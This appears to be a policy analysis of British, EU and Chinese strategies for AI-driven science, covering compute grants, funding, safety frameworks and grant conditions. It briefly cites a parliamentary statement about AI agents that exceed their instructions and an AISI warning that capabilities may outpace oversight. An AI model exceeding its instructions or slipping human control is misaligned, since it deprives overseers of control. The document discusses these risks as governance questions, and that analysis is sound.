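The strategy measures computing time in GPU hours. One GPU hour is an hour of work by one GPU, the kind of chip that trains most AI models. Newcomers can apply for up to 10,000 hours over three months, equivalent to four or five chips running continuously. Larger projects can get between 200,000 and 1 million hours over six months, or roughly 45 to 230 chips. For a mission, a team can use most of a supercomputer for two weeks, for up to 1.4 million hours, or about 4,200 chips.

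These are large amounts for a university, and scientists have used them. A Cambridge team led by Gábor Csányi is developing MACE, a foundation model that predicts how atoms in molecules and materials behave. Researchers at Oxford used 10,000 hours for work on cancer vaccines. The strategy describes who may apply and how much time they can have, but does not require a safety check as a condition of access.

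#### The 100-day drug target

The first mission is to develop "trial-ready drugs within 100 days by 2030". A trial-ready drug is one that doctors can begin to test in people. The government expects AI to help at several stages:

1. AI agents search scientific papers, genetic data and health records for a target, often a protein that a drug could act on to treat the disease.
2. Models look for a molecule that binds tightly to the target. To train them, a group called OpenBind is measuring how drugs and proteins fit together, using the Diamond Light Source X-ray facility and £8 million of public money.
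3. Further models predict how the body will absorb and break down the molecule and whether it will be toxic. A £30 million research hub is to develop better preclinical tests, partly to reduce the use of animals.
4. Regulators judge whether they can rely on this evidence. The government has promised to give them the expertise to do so.

Regulators may be the bottleneck. AI can suggest a molecule in hours, but animal safety studies can take months, so many drugs will miss the 100-day target unless regulators accept predictions in place of some of those studies.

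The target also does not specify when the 100 days begin, how many drugs must meet it or what kind. Scientists had an mRNA vaccine against Covid-19 in 63 days because they had spent years developing the technology for other diseases. The government could meet the target with another such vaccine even if new dementia pills took as long to develop as they do now. Those pills would still need years of clinical trials, and for that stage the government promises only to "contribute" to faster treatment.

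### Where the money has gone

The strategy is to receive up to £137 million, about 7% of a £2 billion AI budget for 2026 to 2030. The science strategy says the £2 billion pays for the whole Action Plan, but in the foreword to the January update, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, described £2 billion as a commitment to expand computing twentyfold. If this is the same money, either he was simplifying or the science programme counts partly as spending on compute.

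| Sum | Purpose | Position |
|---|---|---|
| £300 million | The Isambard-AI and Dawn supercomputers | Both are running |
| £750 million | The next national supercomputer, in Edinburgh | Committed |
| Up to £250 million | Cloud computing for the AI Research Resource | Earmarked |
| Up to £137 million | The AI for Science Strategy | A ceiling; spending so far is unclear |
| Up to £500 million | The Sovereign AI Unit | A ceiling; the unit had made three equity investments by June 2026 |
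| £60 million | More for Sovereign AI | Announced in October 2026 |

A British government with a majority in the House of Commons rarely has trouble passing its budget, so these promises are more likely to be funded than the American ones that still need a vote in Congress. But three of the six rows include the words "up to", so the government could spend much less on those and still keep its promises.

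Most of the visible money has gone to computing. The money for start-ups is harder to follow, partly because ministers seem to have announced it more than once. The January update gave the Sovereign AI Unit up to £500 million. *Reeves tells AI entrepreneurs to come to UK amid new institute* (Learmouth, 2026) reports that Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, announced a £500 million commitment to AI start-ups in March. This was probably the same money. The UK government's *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices* quotes her arguing that Britain should not leave AI to countries "whose values may differ from ours". In *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*, Reeves said that by June the Sovereign AI Unit had bought stakes in three companies and given computing time to six.

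Funding for autonomous laboratories is the hardest to trace. The UK government promised that the Sovereign AI Unit would invite bids to build or expand them, but did not say how much money would be available, and it is unclear how much the unit has awarded. The best-known British example, the £81 million Materials Innovation Factory in Liverpool, was already running when the strategy appeared. The University of Liverpool and Unilever founded it, and its staff built the mobile robot chemist. Private investors are spending far more. Lila Sciences, Periodic Labs and a few other companies that want to automate discovery had raised almost $1 billion between them by November 2025.

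### The promised framework for safe deployment

The strategy's main safety commitment covers AI systems that carry out the "full end-to-end workflow" of research, from choosing a question to writing up the results. The UK government promised to work with the teams building these systems on a "framework for safe deployment", and to consider how the systems could affect biological security. One partner would be the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research that Clifford chaired when he wrote the Action Plan. ARIA had asked researchers to propose exploratory "AI scientist" projects.

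A framework could be anything from voluntary guidance to binding terms. If it were guidance, the invented enzyme laboratory could receive a British grant, ignore the advice on checking AI designs for toxins, and let its robots make whatever the AI proposed. The framework would be a safety condition only if ARIA or UKRI, the main public research funder, wrote that advice into the grant, so that the laboratory could lose its money for skipping the check.

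It is unclear whether the government has finished the framework and, if it has, whether anyone must follow it. The strategy set no date for it and named no body to enforce it, and ministers did not make bids for autonomous laboratories conditional on it. Responsibility for AI has since moved. Narayan signed the strategy as a minister in the science department but now works from the Cabinet Office. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament in October 2026, lists many measures against AI risks but does not mention the framework. This omission is weak evidence of what happened to the framework, because the statement was mostly about cyberattacks and AI agents that exceed their instructions.

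ARIA's own rules could matter more than the framework. The strategy does not explain what ARIA requires of its AI scientist teams, and it is unclear whether they must screen biological designs or keep a person in charge of the robots. Clifford cited ARIA as a model for allocating compute because it can act quickly and independently. That independence would also let ARIA impose or omit strict checks without waiting for ministers.

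It makes sense to write such a framework with the developers, because they know best how their systems go wrong. An AI scientist might contaminate its own results, order the wrong chemical or repeat a dangerous reaction because the yield was high, and officials are unlikely to foresee all of these failures. But developers also have an interest in light rules, so someone else should decide which of their suggestions to make compulsory.

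The rest of the strategy's discussion of responsible AI is mainly about accuracy. The government is concerned that AI tools generate false information and could damage the integrity of research, and it is funding studies of how AI changes science. Integrity rules would help against invented data but would not prevent a laboratory from making something dangerous and reporting it accurately.

### The AI Security Institute

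The institute that Clifford wanted to protect is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). Britain founded it in 2023, and it has become the country's main source of expertise on frontier AI. The government gave it £240 million in the 2025 spending review. By January 2026 it had more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 frontier models.

AISI's weakness is that companies choose whether to give it access to their models. Narayan told Parliament in October 2026 that the government had spent several weeks working with AI companies and American officials to "retain access" to models before their release. The talks succeeded, and AISI's scientists were testing new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A regulator with a legal right of access would not have needed the talks. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation also cannot guarantee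 that companies will report incidents, or that they will act when AISI thinks a model is more dangerous than they do.

AISI's work helps science most when a laboratory builds its AI scientist on a frontier model that AISI has tested. Even then, testing the model cannot show what will happen when someone connects it to robots and a supply of DNA. AISI, like its American counterpart CAISI, may also miss specialised biological design tools if it concentrates on frontier models.

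### The October 2026 package

On 24 October 2026 the new chancellor, John Healey, announced AI measures for his coming Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists four main items on security:

- £165 million for biosecurity, of which £100 million is for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for monitoring biological threats and developing treatments for priority pathogens
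- £120 million more for AISI
- £60 million for AI-powered cyber defences
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure

AISI's new funding and its earlier £240 million total more than two and a half times the maximum funding for the AI for Science Strategy.

The biosecurity lab will be an independent non-profit organisation. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), it will start by working to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical help. None of this is cash (Stan, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026), so the lab will have to pay for wages and equipment from the government's £100 million or from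 the charitable donations ministers hope to attract.

#### Parallel spending or a condition?

The funding for biosecurity and for AISI is parallel safety spending. The Cabinet Office gives the lab no role in approving other people's research, and a university does not need the lab's permission to build an autonomous laboratory. AISI cannot stop a company from releasing a model. Nothing in the published plans suggests that a scientist funded under the AI for Science Strategy would have to work differently if both organisations closed.

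The lab is also partly a science programme. It will use frontier AI to find vaccines and treatments, which is close to what the drug mission does, and the government already expected in its strategy that the mission's tools would help in a pandemic. Some of the £165 million is therefore better described as funding to speed up science for a protective purpose.

The lab is still a reasonable way to spend the money. A grant condition binds only people who take grants, whereas good detection systems and vaccines help against natural outbreaks, accidents in private companies and attackers who never applied for public funding. But the lab cannot stop an accident from happening. The government could also require designs to be checked before robots make them, which would cost very little by comparison.

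OpenAI and Anthropic build models that could add to biological risk, and they will also supply the tools for defending against it. The Cabinet Office describes their support as "trusted access", which normally means that a company lets approved users do work it restricts for the public. This is sensible for a laboratory that has to study pathogens, but it makes the lab dependent on companies that the government may one day want to regulate, because credits, unlike cash, would lose their value if a company withdrew.

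### Where the frontier AI bill stands

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. More than two years later, the government has not introduced a bill to do this. In September, Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, the chair of the business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

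In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI. It listed ten gaps, including that the government has no statutory right to see a model before release, cannot require developers to report incidents and has no power to halt a dangerous release. The MPs want targeted laws, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention.

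For now ministers have turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as energy, water and health care. In mid-October the government proposed a new clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece for the website UnHerd, explains that the clause could apply to AI developers because, if a power company used an AI model, the model's developer might count as one of its critical suppliers.

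Smith objects that Parliament would have little time to examine such broad powers. She also cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain has no general-purpose frontier developer, so a delay could leave its scientists and cyber defenders without the best tools. That is a real drawback, though 7% is modest, and some of the delays could have been worthwhile if they gave someone time to fix a dangerous model.

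It is unclear whether the clause survived. The bill had not become law by 30 November, when *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) still listed it among the government's plans. Even with the clause, the bill would be about protecting essential services, so it would probably not cover an autonomous biology laboratory.

On the same day, Andy Burnham, now prime minister, gave evidence to a committee of senior MPs. He read from a letter in which AISI warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). AISI added that it was highly uncertain about this. Burnham proposed four principles for an international agreement: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI for good. His office describes AI for good as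 AI "built for science and medicine" and kept away from bad actors, so the government's safety principles now also include the promise of faster science.

When the MPs asked about a British AI bill, Burnham replied that international principles should come first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he hopes the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, will agree a "Manchester Compact" at its summit that November. The government has set no timetable for a domestic law.

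Britain has some reason to wait for an international agreement. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, so a law that only Britain enforced might do little more than delay some of their releases there. But countries can take a long time to agree, and Burnham himself accepted that governments might have to act before the summit. Britain also already sets the terms of its research grants, so it could require safety checks from the scientists it funds without a treaty or a new law.

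## The European Union's strategy for AI in science

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, adopted its plan for AI in science on 8 October 2025, about six weeks before the British strategy and the Genesis order. The plan shares their aim of faster discovery, but its legal setting differs because the EU already had a general law on AI and its research programme could already refuse or end a grant on ethical grounds. Scientists who take EU money therefore face safety conditions, although most of these predate the plan, and the AI law exempts much of what those scientists build.

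### Catching up with America and China

The European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) argues mainly that Europe has fallen behind. Europe led the world in scientific papers that used AI until 2017, when China and the United States began to overtake it. The EU now has 3% of AI patents and less than 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with 75% for the United States and 15% for China. Private developers outside the EU build most of the leading biological AI models.

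The Commission worries about dependence on companies as well as speed. Academics who cannot get time on a public supercomputer often turn to a company's machines and models, and may then find it hard to switch. If the company raises its prices or withdraws a model, their research suffers. This is a good reason to fund public computers and open scientific models, even if AI speeds up science only a little.

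The strategy has two objectives, which match the two versions of the acceleration rationale. "AI in science" means helping researchers in every field use AI. "Science for AI" means research that makes AI more capable, including through a network of frontier AI laboratories. The Commission expects each to help the other, but it gives much more evidence for the first.

The strategy also argues that rules can speed up the use of AI, an argument the White House mostly does not make. Only 38% of Europeans trust scientific discoveries made with AI. In one survey, 81% of researchers had concerns about AI models, such as their accuracy or ethics, and 63% said a lack of guidelines held them back. Better rules might reassure them. But distrust does not seem to stop scientists from using AI. Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* (2025) reports that in a survey of more than 3,000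 researchers by the publisher Elsevier, 58% had used an AI tool for work, up from 37% a year earlier, even though more of them called AI unreliable than trustworthy.

### What RAISE is and how a scientist would use it

The strategy's main project is the Resource for AI Science in Europe, or RAISE (unrelated to New York's RAISE Act). It grew out of a promise by Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, to create a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. RAISE is a "virtual institute" that links existing laboratories, without a central site or giant machine like CERN's. It is meant to pool computing, data, researchers and funding from the EU, its member states and companies.

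Suppose a soil scientist in Poland wants to predict where PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, will build up in farmland. If RAISE works as planned, the project would go like this:

1. The scientist looks for partners, data and computing on the RAISE Hub, a website that opened on 15 October 2026, according to EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026).
2. A RAISE network of laboratories working on agriculture and pollution takes the scientist on as an outside partner, with a grant of up to €60,000.
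3. A "Data Lab" cleans the soil measurements and combines them with records from other countries.
4. The team trains its model on a European supercomputer. Selected EU-funded projects can skip a second scientific review and go ahead of other users.
5. The network shares the data and the model with other RAISE laboratories.

Only the first and fourth steps were clearly available by early December 2026. The networks had not started work, and the Commission was still inviting proposals for how a Data Lab for science should operate. Innovation Israel lists the deadline for proposals as 2 February 2027.

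Governance is also unfinished. The Commission promised an academic advisory board and a structure representing scientists, companies and member states, with a link to the AI Board, where national governments coordinate on the EU's AI law. For now, a project called SCIANCE supports RAISE's development. It began in January 2026 and brings together research organisations in five areas, from physics to the social sciences (OpenAIRE's *SCIANCE project kicks off* (2026)). The Commission aims to bring member states in as full partners by 2028. National governments provide about 90% of public research funding in the EU, so RAISE can do little to end duplication unless they agree to coordinate their grants.

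### What RAISE had funded by late 2026

| Call | Budget | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific foundation models for materials, climate, pollution and agriculture | About €30 million | Closed; the winners are unclear |
| Network for materials science | €15 million | One of five proposals chosen |
| Network for agriculture and pollution | €12.8 million | One of six proposals chosen |
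| Doctoral networks | €30 million | Applications closed on 24 November |
| Automated laboratories for materials and food | €29.5 million | Planned for 2027 |

The budgets add up to about €117 million, and the Commission set aside another €3 million for a secretariat. But the strategy gives the pilot's size as €108 million, and *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* gives it as €107 million, so these totals probably do not include every call.

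The two networks are the clearest result so far. Reviewers judged nine of the eleven proposals good enough to fund, and applicants requested about €120 million in total for those nine. The Commission had €27.8 million and chose two. Ideal-ist's *Thematic Networks of Excellence for AI in Science*, a page for applicants, estimates that the winners will sign their grant agreements around 21 December 2026. More than a year after its launch, RAISE had produced a website, a coordinating project and two chosen networks, but no scientific result attributable to it.

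At a summit in Dublin in October 2026, Nvidia, Google DeepMind, the French AI company Mistral, the drug maker Sanofi and other companies made the first pledges to the scheme, which can include model access, computing, data and training (The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026)). The Commission describes these as in-kind contributions meant to complement public funding. Mistral and CERN also agreed to build what they describe as the largest foundation model in physics. The Commission asks for support that goes beyond a company's "direct commercial interests", but a company can still gain users by giving away its own products, as with the American pledges.

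### How much of the money is new

Almost all of the public money in the strategy comes from an existing programme, Horizon Europe, the EU's €93.5 billion research programme for 2021 to 2027. The RAISE pilot amounts to about 0.1% of that budget.

| Sum | Purpose | What kind of money it is |
|---|---|---|
| About €107 million | The RAISE pilot | Existing Horizon Europe money |
| Up to €600 million | Access to AI gigafactories for scientists and start-ups | Existing Horizon Europe money, moved from other uses |
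| €1.6 billion in 2025 | All AI research in Horizon Europe, including about €700 million for AI in science | Spending planned before the strategy |
| Double those yearly amounts by 2028 | AI research and AI in science | An aim; the Commission will "seek to" reach it |
| €175 billion | The whole of Horizon Europe for 2028 to 2034 | A Commission proposal from July 2025 |

The RAISE pilot is small compared with what the EU already spends on AI in science. If the Commission doubles its 2025 figures, the field would receive around €1.4 billion a year, about thirteen times the pilot's entire budget. The aim of doubling therefore matters more than RAISE's launch budget, but it depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which every member state and the European Parliament must agree to. They were still negotiating that budget in November 2026.

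The Commission wants to expand RAISE under that budget. It also proposes a "moonshot" on next-generation AI. Liviu Stirbat, who heads the Commission's unit for AI in science, told the RAISE launch conference that the moonshot would look beyond large language models to AI based on physics and other sciences. He argued that Europe should prepare to lead the next kind of AI instead of chasing the current one. This might work if a new approach replaces today's models, but if language models keep improving, Europe would be funding an alternative while its scientists still depended on American and Chinese models.

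### Whether the AI factories serve scientists

The EU uses the term "AI factory" for a public supercomputer suited to AI, with staff who help people use it. The Commission expected the factories to more than triple the AI computing available on the EU's shared supercomputers. Scientists can already use many of these machines. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) places one of them, JUPITER, among the world's ten most powerful, and a second machine of the same class is due in 2027. Many of the factories specialise in particular sciences, so this part of the plan serves researchers well.

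The gigafactories would be much larger data centres for training and running the biggest AI models, with companies as the main investors. The Commission opened bidding for up to seven in July 2026 and hoped to attract about €10 billion of public money, including member states' contributions, and another €20 billion from private investors, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, pointed out that only about €1 billion had been committed at that point. She added that the chips would still be American, which weakens the case that the centres would help make Europe independent.

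Nobody had submitted a bid for the AI gigafactories by late October. The Commission extended the deadline to 3 December (Economía Digital, *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA*, 2026), and it is unclear whether any bids arrived by then. The dispute over the next EU budget has also delayed the plan, according to Stanciuc's *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (2026).

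Even a finished gigafactory would mainly serve industry, not science. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) quotes the tender, which calls for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". Scientists would get the share that Horizon Europe buys, which they would split with start-ups. The €600 million set aside for this is more than five times the RAISE pilot's budget. Until a gigafactory is built, the Commission would help researchers more by spending that money on the public supercomputers they already use.

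### Two cases under the AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is a general law rather than one specific to science. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and to developers of general-purpose models.

#### A university's own protein model

Suppose a Dutch university trains a model on protein structures and uses it to design enzymes in its own automated laboratory.

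1. While the university is building and testing the model, the Act does not apply. Article 2(8) leaves out research and development that takes place before a model reaches the market or enters use.
2. The Act still does not apply when the university's scientists start using the model. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that someone has developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The exemption also covers what the model produces.
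3. The university then shares the model with other laboratories. If they use it only for research, the exemption probably still holds, but a company that builds a commercial product on the model could not count on it.
4. Finally, some of the scientists start a company and sell access to drug makers. Their customers are also doing research, so it is debatable whether the model still has that sole purpose. The Commission has promised to study how the exemption should work for such spin-offs.

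Losing the exemption might change little. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model is normally general-purpose if it took a lot of computing to train and can generate language, or make images or video from text. A model that only designs proteins would rarely qualify. Enzyme design is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses either, although a medical device that relied on the model might be high-risk.

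The model could therefore go from a university to the market without anyone having a duty under the AI Act to test whether it can design a toxin. The Commission warns in the strategy that the growing abilities of biological models increase the risk of misuse and require "special mitigation measures". But the guidance it recommends is for developers of general-purpose models, who mostly do not build biological ones. It also plans a hub to evaluate scientific AI models by 2027. The hub would be parallel safety spending, because the plan gives it no power to stop a laboratory from using a model that did badly.

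#### The same university with a commercial frontier model

Now suppose the university subscribes to a frontier model and asks it to plan the enzyme experiments. The developer made that model for many purposes, so the research exemption does not cover it, even when the customer is a scientist. Most of the duties fall on the developer:

- Under Article 53, every developer of a general-purpose model sold in the EU must document how it built and tested the model, give the necessary information to companies that build on it, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open models can skip some of the documentation.
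- Under Article 55, developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a level that frontier models now pass.

These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the start of enforcement by the Commission. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, require a developer to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither CAISI nor Britain's AISI has comparable powers. A voluntary code of practice shows developers one way to comply, and lists help with biological and chemical weapons among the risks they should assess.

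The university has few duties. It could count as the developer of a new model if it retrained the frontier model heavily enough, but the guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original, which no university could easily afford. If the university connects the model to its robots, the combined system is probably exempt because it was built purely for research, although the frontier model inside it is not. The developer must check whether its model gives dangerous biological advice, but the Act requires nobody to check what happens when the model can order DNA and run experiments.

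#### What changed in July 2026

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It also banned AI tools that make fake nude images. These changes hardly affect either case. The delay would matter only if the protein model ended up in something like a medical device, whose manufacturer would then have longer to prepare.

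The strategy does not cover DNA orders. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a separate law, the Biotech Act, that would require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders. Unlike the American rule, it would also cover privately funded buyers. It is unclear how soon the proposal could take effect.

### What can stop an EU grant

The AI Act does not regulate most research, so the conditions in Horizon Europe grants matter more for safety. They rely on a procedure that the Commission used for biology and medicine long before the current interest in AI.

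A university that applies for RAISE money must fill in an ethics self-assessment, with questions about AI, personal data, animals and dangers to health or the environment. Ethics experts then screen the successful proposals and examine the difficult ones more closely. They can require measures such as an independent adviser or an extra safety procedure, which become part of the grant agreement. The university must also declare whether someone could misuse its results. If the answer worries the Commission, security experts study the proposal and can advise against funding it.

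| Condition | What it requires | Can it stop the money? |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics review | Meet ethical standards and any changes the experts demand | Yes; the Commission must reject or end a project that is ethically unacceptable |
| Misuse check | Declare results that could cause harm and take the agreed precautions | Yes; the Commission can reject or end the project |
| Dual-use rules | Get a licence before exporting sensitive goods or technology that have both civilian and military uses | This is general law, but breaking it could also put the grant at risk |
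| Ban on Chinese organisations | No organisation established in China may take part in the AI in science calls | Yes, but this is a security rule |
| Human oversight of automated laboratories | Show how people will keep the system accurate, safe and ethical | A weak answer can lose the competition |
| Living Guidelines on generative AI | Use AI tools responsibly and openly | Not by themselves; they are advice |

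The ethics review and the misuse check are true safety conditions because they apply to AI-aided research, someone outside the project examines the answers, and the university can lose its grant. Their weakness is that they depend on what applicants foresee. A team can describe the enzymes it hopes to make, but an AI agent may propose thousands of designs after the review. The reviewers could require a check on every design before the robots make it, but no general rule obliges them to.

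The calls for automated laboratories, planned for 2027, go a little further on safety than the American and British programmes. Applicants must show how a laboratory in which AI plans and runs the experiments will include "human oversight and interaction". The best proposals will presumably say who can stop the robots and when. But the calls set no test that a system must pass, so the effect of the requirement depends largely on how strictly reviewers mark this part.

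The Living Guidelines are mainly about honest research. They advise scientists to take responsibility for what an AI tool produces, be open about using it and keep confidential material out of it. The Commission updates them regularly and presented its most extensive revision in October 2026. The guidelines should help with problems such as invented citations, but are not designed to prevent dangerous experiments. According to RAISE's *Open Science & Trustworthy AI*, a RAISE working group is trying to agree on common principles for trustworthy AI in science. These would be binding only if funders adopted them.

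### What researchers and companies object to

Most of the complaints at the launch of RAISE in Copenhagen were about money and speed. Nathan Benaich, an AI investor who co-writes a yearly report on the industry, told Science|Business that EU investments in AI were "perpetually 10-100 times too small". Jan Palmowski, who leads an association of research universities, supported RAISE but wanted far more ambitious funding after the pilot. The Commission responds that RAISE is only a pilot and that it wants to expand it from 2028.

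Benaich is right about the pilot if Europe wants to compete in building frontier models. If the aim is to help scientists use AI, the roughly €700 million that Horizon Europe planned to spend on AI in science in 2025 is a better figure to compare, and it makes the gap with other countries much smaller.

Others found RAISE unclear. Benaich attended three sessions on it and said he still had no idea "what it is in concrete terms". Thomas Jørgensen of the European University Association called it "a process rather than a structure". Maria Cristina Russo, a Commission director, replied that it was about "connecting the dots" between scientists who already work in Europe. She also argued, three weeks before Trump signed the Genesis order, that the United States and China were strong in AI but had no strategy for using it in science.

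The third complaint was that Horizon Europe is slow and rigid. Science|Business warned that some projects might not start until 2028 or 2029, though the first two networks should start well before then. Anna Kreshuk, a machine learning expert at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, said that current projects had fixed their plans before ChatGPT appeared and could not easily change them. Ekaterina Zaharieva, the research commissioner, agreed and wants to let scientists change direction mid-project. That would help in such a fast-moving field, but it would make an ethics review at the start less useful unless a major change of plan required another review.

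Industry has complained more about the AI Act than about RAISE. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. They argued that the rules were unclear and would make Europe less competitive. The Commission refused at first, then proposed a delay for high-risk systems that autumn, and the Digital Omnibus granted it. The duties on general-purpose models went ahead.

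For university scientists, the bigger difficulty is probably knowing which rules apply to them, since the research exemption is broad but its limits are unclear. The Commission has offered a help desk and "regulatory sandboxes", in which developers can test a system under a regulator's supervision. It has also promised to report by the end of 2027 on how it has carried out the strategy. A laboratory that hopes to sell its model before then would benefit more from clear guidance on spin-offs.

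## China's "AI Plus" policy for science

In the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), China's central government told every province and ministry to bring AI into nearly everything they oversee. Most people call the document the "AI Plus" opinions, and it was issued six weeks before the EU adopted its strategy. In Chinese government, "opinions" are guidance that ministries and local governments turn into their own plans. These opinions contain no budget and create no legal duties for scientists. They cover six fields, and science and technology come first.

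### What the State Council wants from science

The State Council divides research into two stages. "From zero to one" means original discovery, and for this it asks officials to:

- explore new kinds of research in which AI drives the work
- develop large scientific models and put them to use
- upgrade research platforms and major scientific facilities with AI
- build high-quality scientific datasets that everyone can share, and get better at combining different types of data

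The State Council also wants AI to help turn discoveries into products, a step it calls "from 1 to N", by connecting research, engineering and product launches more closely, especially in biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G. It asks social scientists and philosophers to study how AI affects people's judgement and ethics.

The opinions call for AI to be broadly and deeply integrated into the six fields by 2027, and for more than 70% of the relevant users to have adopted smart devices and AI agents by then. Adoption should pass 90% by 2030, and China should have fully entered an "intelligent economy" by 2035. Science is one of the six fields, so the 2027 goal covers it, but the opinions set no numerical target for science, and the adoption percentages don't measure scientific discoveries.

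The State Council assumes that AI speeds up discovery but does not estimate by how much. The policy's science paragraphs follow the narrow version of the acceleration rationale. Later paragraphs call for more capable general models, better AI chips and very large computing clusters, which belong to the broad version. But most of the document is about using AI. Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy* compares the policy with "Internet Plus", a 2015 policy for moving ordinary business online, in which AI was only the eleventh item. A government that mainly wants factories, hospitals and laboratories to use AI needs good, cheap models more than the best model in the world. That may be one reason the State Council supports open-source AI so strongly.

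### From the 2023 programme to the new five-year plan

China's policy on AI for science is older than "AI Plus". In March 2023 the Ministry of Science and Technology and the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), which funds basic research, launched a programme called AI for Science. *Special Project of AI for Science Unveiled* (Li, 2023) lists its subjects as mathematics, physics, chemistry, astronomy, drug discovery, gene research, crop and animal breeding, and new materials. Global Times' *China aims to move ahead in AI race* (2023) describes the programme as a way to carry out an earlier State Council plan for AI. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything*, that plan dates from 2017 and aimed to make China a global leader in AI by 2030.

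In November 2024 NSFC opened a programme on data science and AI. NYU Shanghai's page for applicants, *2024 NSFC Special Program “Frontier Exploration in Data Science and Artificial Intelligence”* (2024), lists a lack of groundbreaking results, high costs, scarce data and "inadequate governance and safety frameworks" among the reasons for it. In 2025 the government's main research programme added projects for AI-driven science. Their rules set no limit on a lead scientist's education, title or age, according to NYU Shanghai's *2025 AI-Driven Scientific Research Projects under the National Key R&D Program*. This is unusually open, since many Chinese grants go only to people with senior titles.

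On 29 September 2026 the science ministry presented its priorities for the 2026–2030 five-year plan. ChinaTechNews' *China Unveils Massive '15th Five-Year Plan' Strategy Targeting AI, Quantum Tech* (2026) lists "intelligent AI scientist platforms" among them, along with synthetic biology and nuclear fusion. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body that runs many of the country's leading research institutes, had just released its own plan for the same years. In it, the academy promised to do more research with AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese Academy of Sciences sets priorities for sci-tech breakthroughs* (2026).

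The academy also leads a new programme of ten projects on questions such as dark matter and how to create synthetic cells. Ma (2026) reports in *China steps up frontier science push with new program* that the scientists will have fewer preset targets, less pressure to publish and more room to fail. This freedom could do as much for original discovery as AI does, because a team that needs papers quickly will probably use AI to write more papers. E Weinan, a mathematician who chairs the academic committee of Beijing's AI for Science Institute, argued in August that China has moved on from building AI tools and now has to reorganise research around them (Science and Technology Daily, *AI for Science Shifts from Efficiency Boost to Systemic Reform of Research*, 2026).

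### How guidance turns into money

The opinions provide no funding, so scientists benefit only when another body opens a funding call or builds a laboratory. The national planning agency coordinates the policy, while ministries and local governments write their own versions. The education ministry published one in April 2026. The western city of Chongqing's version, 重庆市人民政府办公厅's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), aims to pass 70% adoption by 2026, a year ahead of the national target, and encourages universities to try AI in materials, life and energy science. Such competition spreads a policy quickly, though it is easier to increase the share of people with smart devices than to improve the quality of research.

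The science ministry's largest channel for AI is a national "major project" on new-generation AI. On 27 November 2026 its office opened the first round for 2027, according to 科学网's *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项项目申报指南发布* (2026), a notice on a Chinese science news site. A team applies as follows:

1. It picks a topic from a detailed guide, which it can read only after logging in to a government website. The proposal must cover all of the topic's performance targets.
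2. It applies between 4 and 27 December, usually with no more than ten institutions.
3. A ministry, province or other approved body recommends the proposal by 4 January 2027.
4. The project office checks the paperwork, and experts question the lead scientist and choose the best proposals.
5. The office assesses the work at key points and decides how to support it from then on.

Any company contributions should generally be in cash, which makes them easier to count than the computing credits American companies have pledged to the Genesis Mission. Only institutions registered in mainland China, or approved institutions in Hong Kong and Macao, can take part. The public notice does not include a budget.

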